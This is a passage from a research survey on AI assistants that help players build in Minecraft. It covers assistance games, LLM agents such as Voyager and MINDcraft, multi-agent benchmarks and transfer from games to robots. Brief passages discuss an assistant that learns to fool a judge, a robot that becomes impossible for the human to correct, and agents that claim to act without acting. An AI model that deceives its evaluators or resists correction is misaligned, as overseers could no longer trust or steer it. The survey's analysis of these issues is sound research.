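Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first, which they call pretrained, works like autocomplete. It learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games with the goal removed, and it acts only when it is fairly sure what the builder will do. The second is a fine-tuned version of the same network that learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions.

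| Assistant, tested with the piKL human model | House completed | Actions by the human model | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned imitator | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

With AssistanceZero's help, the human model made 66 fewer placements and removals, a 27% reduction. It also finished slightly more of the house, but that difference is within the margin of error.

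The pretrained assistant may have done poorly because it predicts the player's next action rather than the goal. Suppose the player is certain to fill a row of eight cells, but in no particular order. Each cell then has only a 1/8 chance of being next, so an assistant that waits until it can predict the next action does nothing. An assistant that predicts the goal can start with any cell, because all eight will be filled.

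*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2024), an early version of the research, reported that AssistanceZero helped simulated humans. The 2025 paper added a study with 16 people. Each participant received a different test house, shown in the game as a transparent blueprint. After a practice round, they built it four times: alone, with the fine-tuned imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The helpers couldn't see the blueprint. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell participants which helper they had.

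Participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0, with margins of 0.3 to 0.5. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several comments praised how it learned from corrections. The 0.9-point difference between AssistanceZero and the expert is better described as a sizeable gap, as in the paper's text, than as "nearly as helpful", the phrase used in one of its captions.

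### Was it a fair comparison?

The fine-tuned imitator had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from. The group tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the best results from them, but we can't tell from nine sessions what imitation would achieve with thousands. AssistanceZero's human model, however, came from the same small set of recordings. This suggests that when recordings are scarce, they are better used to build a practice partner than to copy the helper. Szlam and colleagues had worried about this shortage of recordings of people helping in 2019.

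The group didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by RLHF. They explain that RLHF normally compares single replies, and that nobody could say whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. This is true of single steps, but the BASALT judges compared whole videos, and people could compare whole building sessions too. They also argue that fine-tuning by imitation often comes close to RLHF in language models, but this is weak support here because their imitator hardly helped. The experiments also don't test the claim about deception, since none of the assistants learned from people's approval.

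MBAG leaves out much of what happens when people build together. The houses are small, and the player has a blueprint that never changes. In creative mode, people often decide what to build as they go. If a player removes a row because they changed their mind, an assistant that assumes a fixed goal will conclude that the row was wrong from the start. It may still do the right thing, but it can't represent the change in the player's goal.

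Without chat, the assistant also learns some things slowly. It can infer the height of a wall from one broken block, but it can't know that the player wants a blue door until a blue block appears, even though the player could have typed this in three words.

### When the assistant misreads the player

An assistant with the wrong model of the human can become impossible to correct, even in a very simple game. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a game in which a human and a robot take turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human places the third. The human may want a tall shape, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. Or they may want a lower shape, which requires the third block to go at the side.

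Suppose the human wants the lower shape and places a block at the side. The robot assumes that the human builds efficiently and takes no account of the robot. A person who wanted the lower shape would certainly make this move, and one who wanted the tall shape would make it half the time. If the robot's belief in the lower shape was $b$ before the move, it is now

$$\frac{b}{b + \frac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

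If $b$ was 0.25, the new belief is 0.40. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human puts the third block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever $b$ starts below 1/3, the human can't get the shape they want.

The robot could instead assume that the human chooses moves partly to inform it. A person who wanted the tall shape would have shown this by building upwards, so a block at the side must mean the lower shape. Wang and colleagues' SHRDLURN used the same reasoning to work out that "remove cyan" didn't mean "remove red". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of assistance games, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies. Other researchers have objected that such a robot depends more on assumptions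 about people, who may not be trying to inform it. The paper replies that such a robot also responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control over the result.

AssistanceZero may share some of the first robot's weakness, because its human model plans as though the assistant will do nothing. But the imitation part of the model learned from people who had a helper, so it may have picked up some of their signals. An MBAG player can also break a misplaced block, whereas the four-block example ends before the human can undo anything.

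### Follow-up work and language models

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) has since given the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. Over $T$ rounds, the pair's total reward falls short of about 63% of the best achievable by an amount that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round halves when they play sixteen times as many rounds, or four times as many if they share a string of random numbers. But the method prescribes how both the human and the assistant learn, so the guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary player.

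The company Gensyn has released BlockAssist, an open-source Minecraft assistant based on AssistanceZero's setup. According to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*, the assistant starts with only basic knowledge of the game's commands and learns how to help from its user's actions. Gensyn calls it an early demo and claims this kind of learning scales better than RLHF because nobody has to label anything.

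Laidlaw and colleagues also propose using assistance games to train language models. The human and the assistant would exchange messages, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and fooling the simulated human wouldn't raise its score, but it might still learn to fool the judge. For programming, the group suggests using hidden software tests as the goal, which would be harder to fool.

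*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming assistant that helps without trying to infer the goal. It learns to write only the predictable part of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create the training examples, the researchers cut off human-written programs at random points. A language model estimated how predictable the following text was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. In the wall example, an assistant that followed the same principle would build the first three rows, which both goals require, and leave the fourth to the player.

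In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often. Like MBAG's pretrained assistant, it acted only when it was confident. But the next piece of a program is easier to predict than the next block in a wall, because programmers mostly write text in order.

Robotics researchers are also using language and vision models to infer goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes CASPER, a system that infers a person's goal from how they steer a robot. After confirmation, the robot carries out the rest of the action by itself.

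The closest attempt to play an assistance game in ordinary language is REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They point out that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals written in natural language. AssistanceZero can assign a probability to each of ten block types in every cell, but there is no comparable list of everything a person might ask for. REVOIR uses a language model to propose a few interpretations of a request and rate how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how the user would answer a question under each interpretation, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if that improvement is greater than the penalty for asking.

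REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that a user may correct a wrong action, as the player did by breaking a block. In a test with ambiguous questions, it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods compared when the simulated users could correct its answers. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no examples from, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. But it had to ask them all before starting the task, so it couldn't act a little, watch the reaction and adjust, as AssistanceZero does. Language models played all the users in these experiments, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real people as an important next step.

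## What did large language models change?

CraftAssist could only carry out requests that fitted its programmers' grammar, and AssistanceZero can't read requests at all. Large language models have learned from so much text that they can interpret "please change the barn to a shop" without anyone writing a grammar for it. They can also write code for a bot to run. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to control Minecraft agents in two ways. In one design, the model receives a text description of the game and replies with commands or code. In the other, a network trained on gameplay receives an instruction and the screen image, and outputs key presses and mouse movements.

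### From a chat message to a program

MINDcraft is an open-source program that connects language models to Minecraft through Mineflayer. Its developers built it mainly for casual play, and White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, turned it into a research platform. Suppose a player called Randy types "bring me four oak logs, then build a stone hut". The agent would handle the request roughly like this:

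1. The program assembles a prompt for the language model. It contains rules of behaviour, a summary of earlier events, the bot's health and inventory, descriptions of the available commands, a few worked examples that resemble the current conversation, and Randy's message.
2. The model writes a reply that includes a command, such as `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)`.
3. The program runs the code behind that command, which finds Randy, walks to him and drops the logs.
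4. The result goes back into the conversation as text. If the bot had no logs, the model can call `!collectBlocks` and then try again.
5. No command builds a hut, so the model calls `!newAction` with a description of one. In response to a second prompt, the model writes JavaScript that places the blocks. The program runs it and returns the output, and the model either corrects its code or stops.

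MINDcraft's 47 commands do much the same job as CraftAssist's task scripts, but CraftAssist has no equivalent of `!newAction`. This command lets a language model write a new program during the game when no existing command does the task, without developers having to add it, as they did for each new CraftAssist ability. People can also read the code afterwards, so MINDcraft keeps some of the ease of debugging that CraftAssist's modular design offered.

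This flexibility brings new kinds of failure. A language model can reply and then do nothing, so MINDcraft's prompt includes an instruction not to answer "On my way!" without adding the command to move. The agent also begins with little information about its surroundings and has to request more through commands such as `!nearbyBlocks`. This keeps the prompt short, but an agent that doesn't check its work may miss mistakes, such as a hut built without a roof. White and colleagues tried adding screenshots and saw little difference, though they did not test this rigorously.

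### Voyager's library of skills

The best-known early agent of this kind is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which plays on its own rather than assisting a user. It uses GPT-4 to choose tasks and write a program for each, with the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

When Voyager tried to craft a stone shovel, the game reported that it needed two more planks before it could make sticks. In response, GPT-4 added code to get the planks. Another time, GPT-4 wrote code to craft an "acacia axe". The program stopped with an error because Minecraft has no such item, and GPT-4 changed the code to make a wooden axe. After each attempt, a separate GPT-4 prompt checks whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. Voyager moves on to another task after four unsuccessful rounds.

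Voyager stores each program that passes the check in a skill library. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a new task, Voyager compares embeddings to find the five most relevant programs and adds them to GPT-4's prompt. New programs can call old ones, so a program that makes an iron pickaxe doesn't have to repeat the code for chopping wood.

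In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. Those agents used methods designed for text tasks, which the researchers had to adapt to Minecraft, so comparing Voyager with and without its library is more informative. The following table gives the average number of prompting rounds each version needed in a new world, starting with an empty inventory. Each version had three attempts per task.

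| Task in a new world | With the skill library | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3 succeeded) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| Bucket of lava | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

Voyager's library of stored programs clearly saved work here, even with so few attempts. It barely changed how quickly Voyager first obtained wooden and stone tools, though, probably because those tasks come too early for stored programs to help much. During free exploration, Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of three runs with the library, and in none without it.

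Voyager found 73% fewer items when it did not check its own work, and 93% fewer when it attempted tasks in random order. It found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5, which means that much of its success depended on the language model.

Voyager's library stores procedures, which CraftAssist's memory could not, but no player taught Voyager these procedures, and the agent itself judged whether they worked. People took part only in a demonstration of building. The version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues couldn't process images, so a person either described what was wrong with a structure or divided the job into smaller steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game. The paper gives no success rate for building with human help.

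### From the screen to the keyboard

OpenAI's VPT, which several BASALT teams used as a starting point, follows the second design. Online videos of Minecraft show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. In 2022, OpenAI therefore trained a network to infer which keys the player was pressing at each moment from the frames before and after it, using about 2,000 hours of recordings from paid players. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and VPT learned to imitate the labelled play. After further training with reinforcement learning, VPT crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games.

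VPT could not take instructions. STEVE-1, which researchers in Toronto published in 2023, adapted VPT to follow them using MineCLIP, a network from the MineDojo project that gives similar embeddings to a video clip and a sentence describing it. The researchers first trained VPT to bring about the situation that a video embedding represents. A second network then converted typed instructions into such embeddings. STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 tasks, such as chopping down a tree or collecting seeds, but these are short tasks from the start of a game, much simpler than building what a player has in mind.

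Vision-language-action models start as models that can already discuss images, and further training teaches them to output actions as well. JARVIS-VLA, from 2025, follows instructions for more than 1,000 small Minecraft tasks, including crafting, smelting and mining. Its developers reported a 40% improvement over the best earlier agent on a selection of these tasks.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, is closer to an assistant because it can talk with the user about what it is doing. It builds on the company's Gemini models and controls many different games through the keyboard and mouse. The developers tested it in MineDojo without training it there first, to see whether its skills carried over to an unfamiliar game.

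These results don't show which of the two designs is better. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that work from pixels because Voyager's software handles perception and movement for it. An agent that writes code can place a hundred blocks with a short loop but may not be able to see the result. A screen-based agent can see that a wall is crooked but has to aim at every block. Most of the recent benchmarks for teamwork and building use the code-writing design.

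### When two agents both make the stew

White and colleagues created a benchmark called MineCollab, in which two to five agents have to cook meals, craft objects or build from a blueprint. Each agent might hold only some of the materials. In one crafting task, one agent has books and another has planks, and they need to make a bookshelf together. All the agents in a team use the same language model.

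| Model | Crafting | Cooking | Building from a blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 64% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 40% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 16% | 36% | 19% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), trained on successful games | 28% | 18% | 20% |

The first two columns give the share of tasks completed, and the last gives the average similarity between the finished building and the blueprint. The smallest model improved a great deal after training on successful games by the 70-billion-parameter model. It then did better than that model at crafting, even though the test used different recipes.

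Success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, even though adding agents should have made the work faster. Some agents duplicated each other's work, as when two of them made rabbit stew. Others used up an ingredient that a teammate needed. In the building tasks, one agent might lay a floor of stone blocks and another might tear it up. MINDcraft allows only two agents to talk to each other at a time, which may have made larger teams harder to coordinate.

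White and colleagues hid some of the instructions to measure how having to explain a plan affects agents' success. In the "Hell's Kitchen" version of the cooking tasks, the agent that has to bake a cake might have the recipe for a baked potato, while its partner has to cook the potato and has the cake recipe. In the crafting tasks, they hid the plan from some agents. Success fell by about 15% ("as much as" 15% in the abstract, "over" 15% in the main text). White and colleagues conclude that communication is the main bottleneck.

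That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. Some agents never asked for the missing plan, which is a failure of communication. Others received it but didn't carry it out properly, which could as easily be a failure to follow a long instruction as a failure to communicate. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by having a program send each agent a perfectly worded recipe at the right moment.

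Better communication may sometimes mean fewer messages. Jian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*, have an agent contact its teammates only if the benefit seems worth the interruption. When the agent gets stuck, it calculates

$$S = w_I I + w_R R + w_C C - (w_H H + w_L L)$$

Here $C$ measures how critical the blocked step is, $R$ how much a teammate could save it, and $I$ how badly the delay would affect later work. $L$ is high if the agent can easily solve the problem alone, and $H$ is high if it has already asked about the same problem. Each is a whole number from 0 to 3, and the weights $w$ set how much each one counts. The agent opens a channel to its teammates if the total is high and keeps working alone if it is low, and a language model decides the cases in between. The calculation resembles the earlier trade-off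 between asking a clarification question and guessing. Jian and colleagues report that their agents completed blueprints better than agents that communicated more freely.

Training can also help agents anticipate each other. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a network that predicts the state of the task and the partner's next action. In one Minecraft task, two agents start on opposite sides of a gap and build a bridge between them. The correct answers for the predictions come from the finished games, much as they came from the human model's recorded moves in AssistanceZero. Chen and colleagues report better results than with a similar training method without the predictions, especially in tasks with many turns.

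### An arch bridge that isn't an arch

In MineCEraft, a single agent has to build from a written requirement. Lee and colleagues used a version of MINDcraft to test language models on 723 instructions for walls, roofs, houses, bridges and domes. A civil engineering specialist designed the task types. The instructions usually leave some details open, so there is no single correct arrangement of blocks. When the instruction is "Build an arch bridge", for example, programs check whether the structure curves and whether all its blocks connect to the ground.

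A task counts as solved only if the structure passes every yes-or-no check that applies. The best model solved fewer than 40% of the tasks:

| What the programs checked | Two engineers | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task solved | About 90% | 39.6% | 38.3% | 26.6% | 0.4% |
| Material | 97.8% | 92.7% | 70.4% | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| Shape | 99.2% | 53.4% | 50.3% | 55.8% | 22.2% |
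| Size | 91.7% | 77.0% | 52.8% | 68.1% | 3.2% |
| Connection to the ground | 98.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 85.0% | 77.8% |

The engineers, who had played Minecraft before, built only 25 of the tasks, so their 90% isn't exactly comparable to the models' overall scores. But the gap in shape scores is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. Fifteen models attempted the same 25 tasks, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Lee and colleagues did not run on the full benchmark. Opus 4.5 had the highest shape score of the fifteen, at 64%. Its materials were correct 95% of the time, so it was much better at choosing blocks than arranging them. The older GPT-4o scored 56% for shape, slightly more than GPT-5 mini's 53% on these tasks.

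The benchmark also measures how efficiently an agent places its blocks. Its score divides the shortest possible path through $n$ blocks, $n - 1$ steps, by the length $L$ of the path the agent actually followed:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{n-1}{L}$$

To lay a 10 × 10 floor, a person would usually go along one row and come back along the next, which takes 99 steps and scores 100%. A simple program loop starts every row from the same side. It takes 90 steps within the rows and 90 between them, so it scores 99/180, or 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini both averaged about 56% across the benchmark, which suggests that they mostly wrote simple loops.

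On a foundation-building task, telling the models to consider the order of placement raised their efficiency from 58% to 79%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 58% to 100%. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt left both models at 58%. Detours didn't slow the agents in this test because the bot placed blocks instantly through a server command, so a low efficiency score is weak evidence of what the models could do if walking took time.

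The prompt also affected other results. MINDcraft's original prompt tells the model to be very brief. When Lee and colleagues removed that instruction, all four models in the paper's table improved by 20 to 40 percentage points at building things in the right order, such as columns before the roof. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini got the shape right less often. The choice of verb also seemed to matter. On a set of roof and column tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the shape requirement every time with "construct" but only half the time with "build", which a player would be more likely to type. These scores appear to rest on very few checks.

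An assistant should sometimes ask about an unclear requirement, but Lee and colleagues told their agents to start building immediately without asking questions. Given "Create a five-bed house", Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each put five beds in a house, while the engineer took the phrase in its usual sense, as a house with five bedrooms. The agents could have resolved this by asking one question. Banning questions makes the models easier to compare, but the scores don't measure how well they would build for someone willing to answer questions.

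The engineers didn't win every task. The language models often found the largest single-room cabin that can be built with 56 planks, which neither engineer found. It is a hollow cube four blocks wide, which uses $4^3 - 2^3 = 56$ planks.

### Twenty seconds to think

TickingCollabBench tests teamwork in a game that may keep running while the agents decide what to do. Yi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 generate task descriptions and kept the 634 that passed a check of whether agents could plausibly complete them. Besides the shelter tasks, teams have to mine blocks that disappear after a set time, or fight a boss that keeps summoning enemies. The agents have different tools, speeds and ranges of view, so most tasks require cooperation.

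The next table gives the results for teams in which one agent collects everyone's observations and plans for all of them. It covers games that pause while the language model responds and games that run in real time.

| Task | GPT-5.1, paused | GPT-5.1, real time | DeepSeek-R1, paused | DeepSeek-R1, real time | Scripted planner with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a shelter in time | 42% | 15% | 26% | 2% | 91% |
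| Mine vanishing blocks | 62% | 5% | 65% | 0% | 80% |
| Defeat a boss | 28% | 6% | 37% | 1% | 59% |

Each request to a language model took about 20 seconds on average, so a team facing a flood in 44 seconds had time for about two decisions. This delay explains the difference between the paused and real-time versions, but not the remaining gap between the paused agents and the scripted planner. Part of that gap exists because the planner knows where the flood will start and when new blocks or enemies will appear. Even with that information, the planner lost 41% of the boss fights, so winning every fight isn't a realistic target.

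When every agent planned for itself and negotiated with the others, GPT-5.1 did worse on the first two tasks, at 24% and 54%, but better against the boss, at 40%. In real time, these teams almost always failed because they spent so long exchanging messages.

A player building a house in creative mode doesn't have to worry about a flood, but 20 seconds is still a long time to wait after typing "stop". MINDcraft has a `!stop` command, but the language model has to read the player's message before it can issue the command. An assistant could avoid this delay by using a script to handle a few urgent words, as CraftAssist's developers would probably have done.

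### The same problems outside Minecraft

In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents in Kaetram, a two-dimensional online role-playing game. They chose it over Minecraft to measure cooperation without the difficulties of navigation and block placement. Agents use thirteen high-level commands, and the game proceeds in turns, so slow replies don't matter. In one task, miners pass ore to a smelter, who passes metal bars to smiths, who make swords and an axe.

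On 100 tasks with 3 to 20 agents, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 52% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. The first three are the smaller, cheaper models of their families, so the scores don't show what larger models could do. Agents still failed to pass on important information, did each other's jobs or lost track of the shared plan. Since AgentWorld makes movement and timing easy, these failures support White and colleagues' view that coordination is difficult in itself.

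AgentWorld also estimates how much of a team's work was useful. A language model starts from the final success and traces back which earlier actions made it possible. In one small task, 12 of 27 actions (44%) contributed. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 32% over all tasks, with each failed task counted as zero. Shu and colleagues conclude that fewer than a third of its actions helped, but the low average reflects the number of failures more than wasted effort in successful tasks. If the 52% of tasks that succeeded account for the whole average, about 62% of actions in those tasks were useful (0.32/0.52).

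### A teammate is not a player

MineCollab, TickingCollabBench and AgentWorld test agents that cooperate only with other agents. In the MineCEraft study, two engineers built structures for comparison, but nobody played alongside the language models. Mohan Doss and colleagues had eight players give a GPT-4o agent tasks of their own, so their study, though small, is better evidence about assistants than any of these benchmarks.

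Agents in a team receive the same written goal and can exchange messages in a fixed format. Jian and colleagues even forbid casual conversation and have the agents use commands such as `REQUEST_MATERIAL`. A human player may not write down a goal, may change it halfway, and probably wants to chat. But an agent that tears up its teammate's floor would be at least as annoying if the teammate were a person, so failures like this matter for assistants even if the success rates don't carry over.

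*CollabBench* (2026) uses language models to imitate players with different personalities in a household game and a cooking game. An anxious partner, for example, might hesitate and send many messages. Teams with these partners took 9.3% more steps in the household game and scored 23.1% lower in the cooking game than ordinary teams of agents. If real players differ at least as much, tests between identical agents will overestimate how well the agents work with people. However, the simulated players are also language models, with personalities described in prompts, so they may not behave like real players.

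None of these benchmark results comes from the strongest models available in late 2026. The most capable models in the two 2026 Minecraft studies with detailed scores were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Newer models might do much better at shapes and planning, or respond faster.

### Has the model already read the guide?

A language model that can make a bookshelf in Minecraft may have worked out the recipe from the game or learned it from text. Minecraft has a large wiki and many guides and forum posts, and much of this text has probably ended up in training data. Wang and colleagues deliberately relied on this knowledge when they had GPT-4 choose Voyager's tasks, because it could already put them in roughly the right order.

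GPT-4 also got some facts about Minecraft wrong. It suggested crafting a copper sword and copper armour, neither of which existed in the game at the time, and tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. Minecraft added copper tools and armour in 2025, so the suggestion would be correct in the current game but is still wrong in the older versions that most research software uses. An assistant needs to check its knowledge against the game it is playing, as Voyager does when an error message shows that an item doesn't exist.

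This prior knowledge is mostly an advantage for players, who don't have to explain what a Nether portal is before asking for help with one. It is more of a problem for researchers who want to know whether an agent can learn or reason, because a success in Minecraft may depend on facts the model would lack in a less familiar setting. The problem also affects agents that have never played the game. SIMA 2 had no training in MineDojo, but the Gemini model behind it was almost certainly trained on text about Minecraft.

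A model can know facts about a structure and still be unable to build it. In the MineCEraft tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the shape right as often when asked for a "SOMD" as when asked for a "slab on metal deck", so it evidently knew the engineering abbreviation. But knowing the terms didn't prevent frequent mistakes in shape. Lee and colleagues also found that chatbots often failed to draw an arch bridge with keyboard characters, although image generators can easily draw one. They take this as evidence that language models don't truly understand arches. That is a strong conclusion to base on one kind of drawing, and they note that Gemini 3 drew something fairly close to an arch.

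MineCollab tests recall more directly by hiding some recipes. Success fell noticeably when it did, which suggests that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably recall every recipe and carry it out. TickingCollabBench adds rules that ordinary Minecraft doesn't have, such as ore that vanishes after about half a minute. GPT-5.1 still completed 62% of those tasks when the game paused for it, so it wasn't just repeating a guide. However, many of the underlying facts, such as which tool mines which block, are the same as in the normal game.

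None of these benchmarks changes a crafting recipe, though such a test would be easy to set up. A bookshelf normally takes six planks and three books, but experimenters could modify the game to require stone instead of planks. An agent that relied on memory would collect wood and fail. MINDcraft's agent can list an item's ingredients with the command `!getCraftingPlan`. If the experimenters updated that list too, an agent that checked it first would get the new recipe right. They could also leave the list unchanged and have a player mention the new recipe in chat. The agent would then have to trust the player over both its training and the list.

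## What carries over to assistants that act in the real world?

Pratik and colleagues at Facebook built droidlet less than two years after the company released CraftAssist. This later version of the agent runs in Minecraft, in a household simulator called Habitat, and on a Locobot, a small wheeled robot with a camera and an arm. Droidlet is the most direct attempt to take a Minecraft assistant out of the game, and it shows which parts of the agent a robot could reuse.

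### "Go to the chair"

When a person tells the robot to "go to the chair", droidlet handles the command as follows:

1. The person enters the command through a control panel on a computer, because the robot has no microphone.
2. The message prompts the robot's vision models to take a more detailed look at the surroundings.
3. The parser translates the sentence into a command to move to an object called a chair.
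4. The Interpreter searches the robot's memory for an object with the tag "chair".
5. If it finds one, it adds a Move task with the chair's stored coordinates. If it finds none, it asks the person for clarification.

Steps 3 to 5 would be the same in Minecraft. The robot's parser has the same design, with a larger grammar and more training data. The robot stores facts about objects in the same kind of memory and puts its questions and movements in the same kinds of queue.

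Most of the new work was in getting objects, such as a chair, into the robot's memory. In Minecraft, the assistant reads the type and position of each block from the game. The robot has only a camera image and depth measurements, so it needs a network that outlines and labels each object. Pratik and colleagues started with a network trained on a public collection of photographs and trained it further on images that a robot had taken in a Facebook office. The office images covered 38 kinds of object and 298 properties.

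The robot also has to recognise when it is seeing the same object twice. As it drives past a chair, it detects the chair from several angles, and each detection could be a new chair. Droidlet compares the appearance and location of each detection with the objects already in memory. If it stores one chair as two, "the chair" becomes ambiguous. If it merges two chairs into one, it can't tell that it should ask which one the person means. Minecraft assistants avoid both errors because a block has the same coordinates from every angle.

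Picking something up takes a single command in Minecraft, but the robot does it with a network trained on data from people's homes. The network uses the camera image to choose a point to grasp and an angle for the gripper. The software then converts that point into a position in the room using the depth measurement.

The paper demonstrates this design but reports no experiments. It doesn't report how often the robot reached the right chair, or whether the Minecraft commands in the parser's training data helped it understand people talking to a robot. The group could have measured the transfer by training one parser with the Minecraft commands and another without them, then testing both on the same robot commands.

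### Do skills learned in games help robots?

Several groups have since measured a different kind of transfer from games to robots. They train a network on recordings of people playing games, train it again on robot demonstrations, and compare it with one trained without the game recordings. Game recordings take much less work to collect. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 people recorded 335 hours of play in a month, while a robot dataset of similar size took 50 people at 13 institutions a year.

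Some of the best-known claims about such transfer were published without tests on a robot. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes its game-playing agent as "a promising path" towards robotics, but lists only virtual test environments, some of them photorealistic scenes generated by another AI model. The agent acts in those scenes through a keyboard and mouse, so the tests can show that it copes with realistic images but not that it could control a machine with weight and momentum.

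Choi and colleagues did run the comparison. They trained a model with one billion parameters on 259 hours of human play from a range of games, and a second version on the same recordings plus 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay. Another network labelled the YouTube videos with key presses and mouse movements, as in OpenAI's work on VPT. The table shows the success rates after robot training:

| Test | No game training | Human play | Human play and YouTube videos |
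|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects in simulation (LIBERO) | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| Long tasks within LIBERO | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| Handling objects in simulation (Meta-World) | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |
| Navigation in simulation (CANVAS) | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Moving a cube with a real arm | 70% | 80% | 80% |

The gain on LIBERO is large, and about five-sixths of it comes from the long tasks. But the model did worse on LIBERO when it trained on both human play and the YouTube videos than when it trained on human play alone. On the tasks that test spatial relations, adding the videos lowered its score to 89.6%, below the 94.4% of the model with no game training. Navigation, by contrast, showed no overall gain until the researchers added the videos. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise human examples and navigation more on high-level planning. That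 would fit the results, but they didn't test it separately.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that skills from games "transfer effectively to real-world physical tasks". The only physical test in the table is the cube test. Each model had 30 attempts, so the scores of 70% and 80% mean 21 and 24 successes. Two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about 45% of the time.

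In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model designed for robots on part of the same collection of recordings. The model learned to predict a player's next key presses and mouse movements, along with the next second of video. It then trained on robot demonstrations, as did a comparison model that had no game training. On LIBERO, game training raised the success rate from 85.9% to 90.6% over 2,000 attempts.

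Results varied widely across the 40 tasks. The model improved on 24, got worse on 10 and stayed the same on 6. It became much better at putting two mugs on their plates (from 14 successes in 50 attempts to 30) but much worse at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket (from 42 to 24). Its success rate on long tasks rose by only 2.4 percentage points, compared with 39.4 in Choi and colleagues' experiment. Its largest gain was on the spatial tasks, where theirs was small. The two groups started from different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show no consistent pattern in what robots learn from games.

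Shan and colleagues also point out that their game-trained model had more training in total. Some of the improvement might come from the extra training rather than anything specific to games. Choi and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. A better control would give the other model an equal amount of training on something else. Minecraft also supplied less than 4% of the recorded hours in Shan and colleagues' selection, so their result is weak evidence about Minecraft in particular.

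### From Minecraft to a robot car

*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025), by some of the researchers behind MineStudio, is the closest test of Minecraft itself. The researchers took an agent that had learned from recordings of Minecraft play and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 automatically generated Minecraft tasks. In each task, the agent received a picture of the target object, outlined and seen from another viewpoint, and had to find the object and interact with it. The training raised the agent's average success rate in Minecraft from 7% to 28%.

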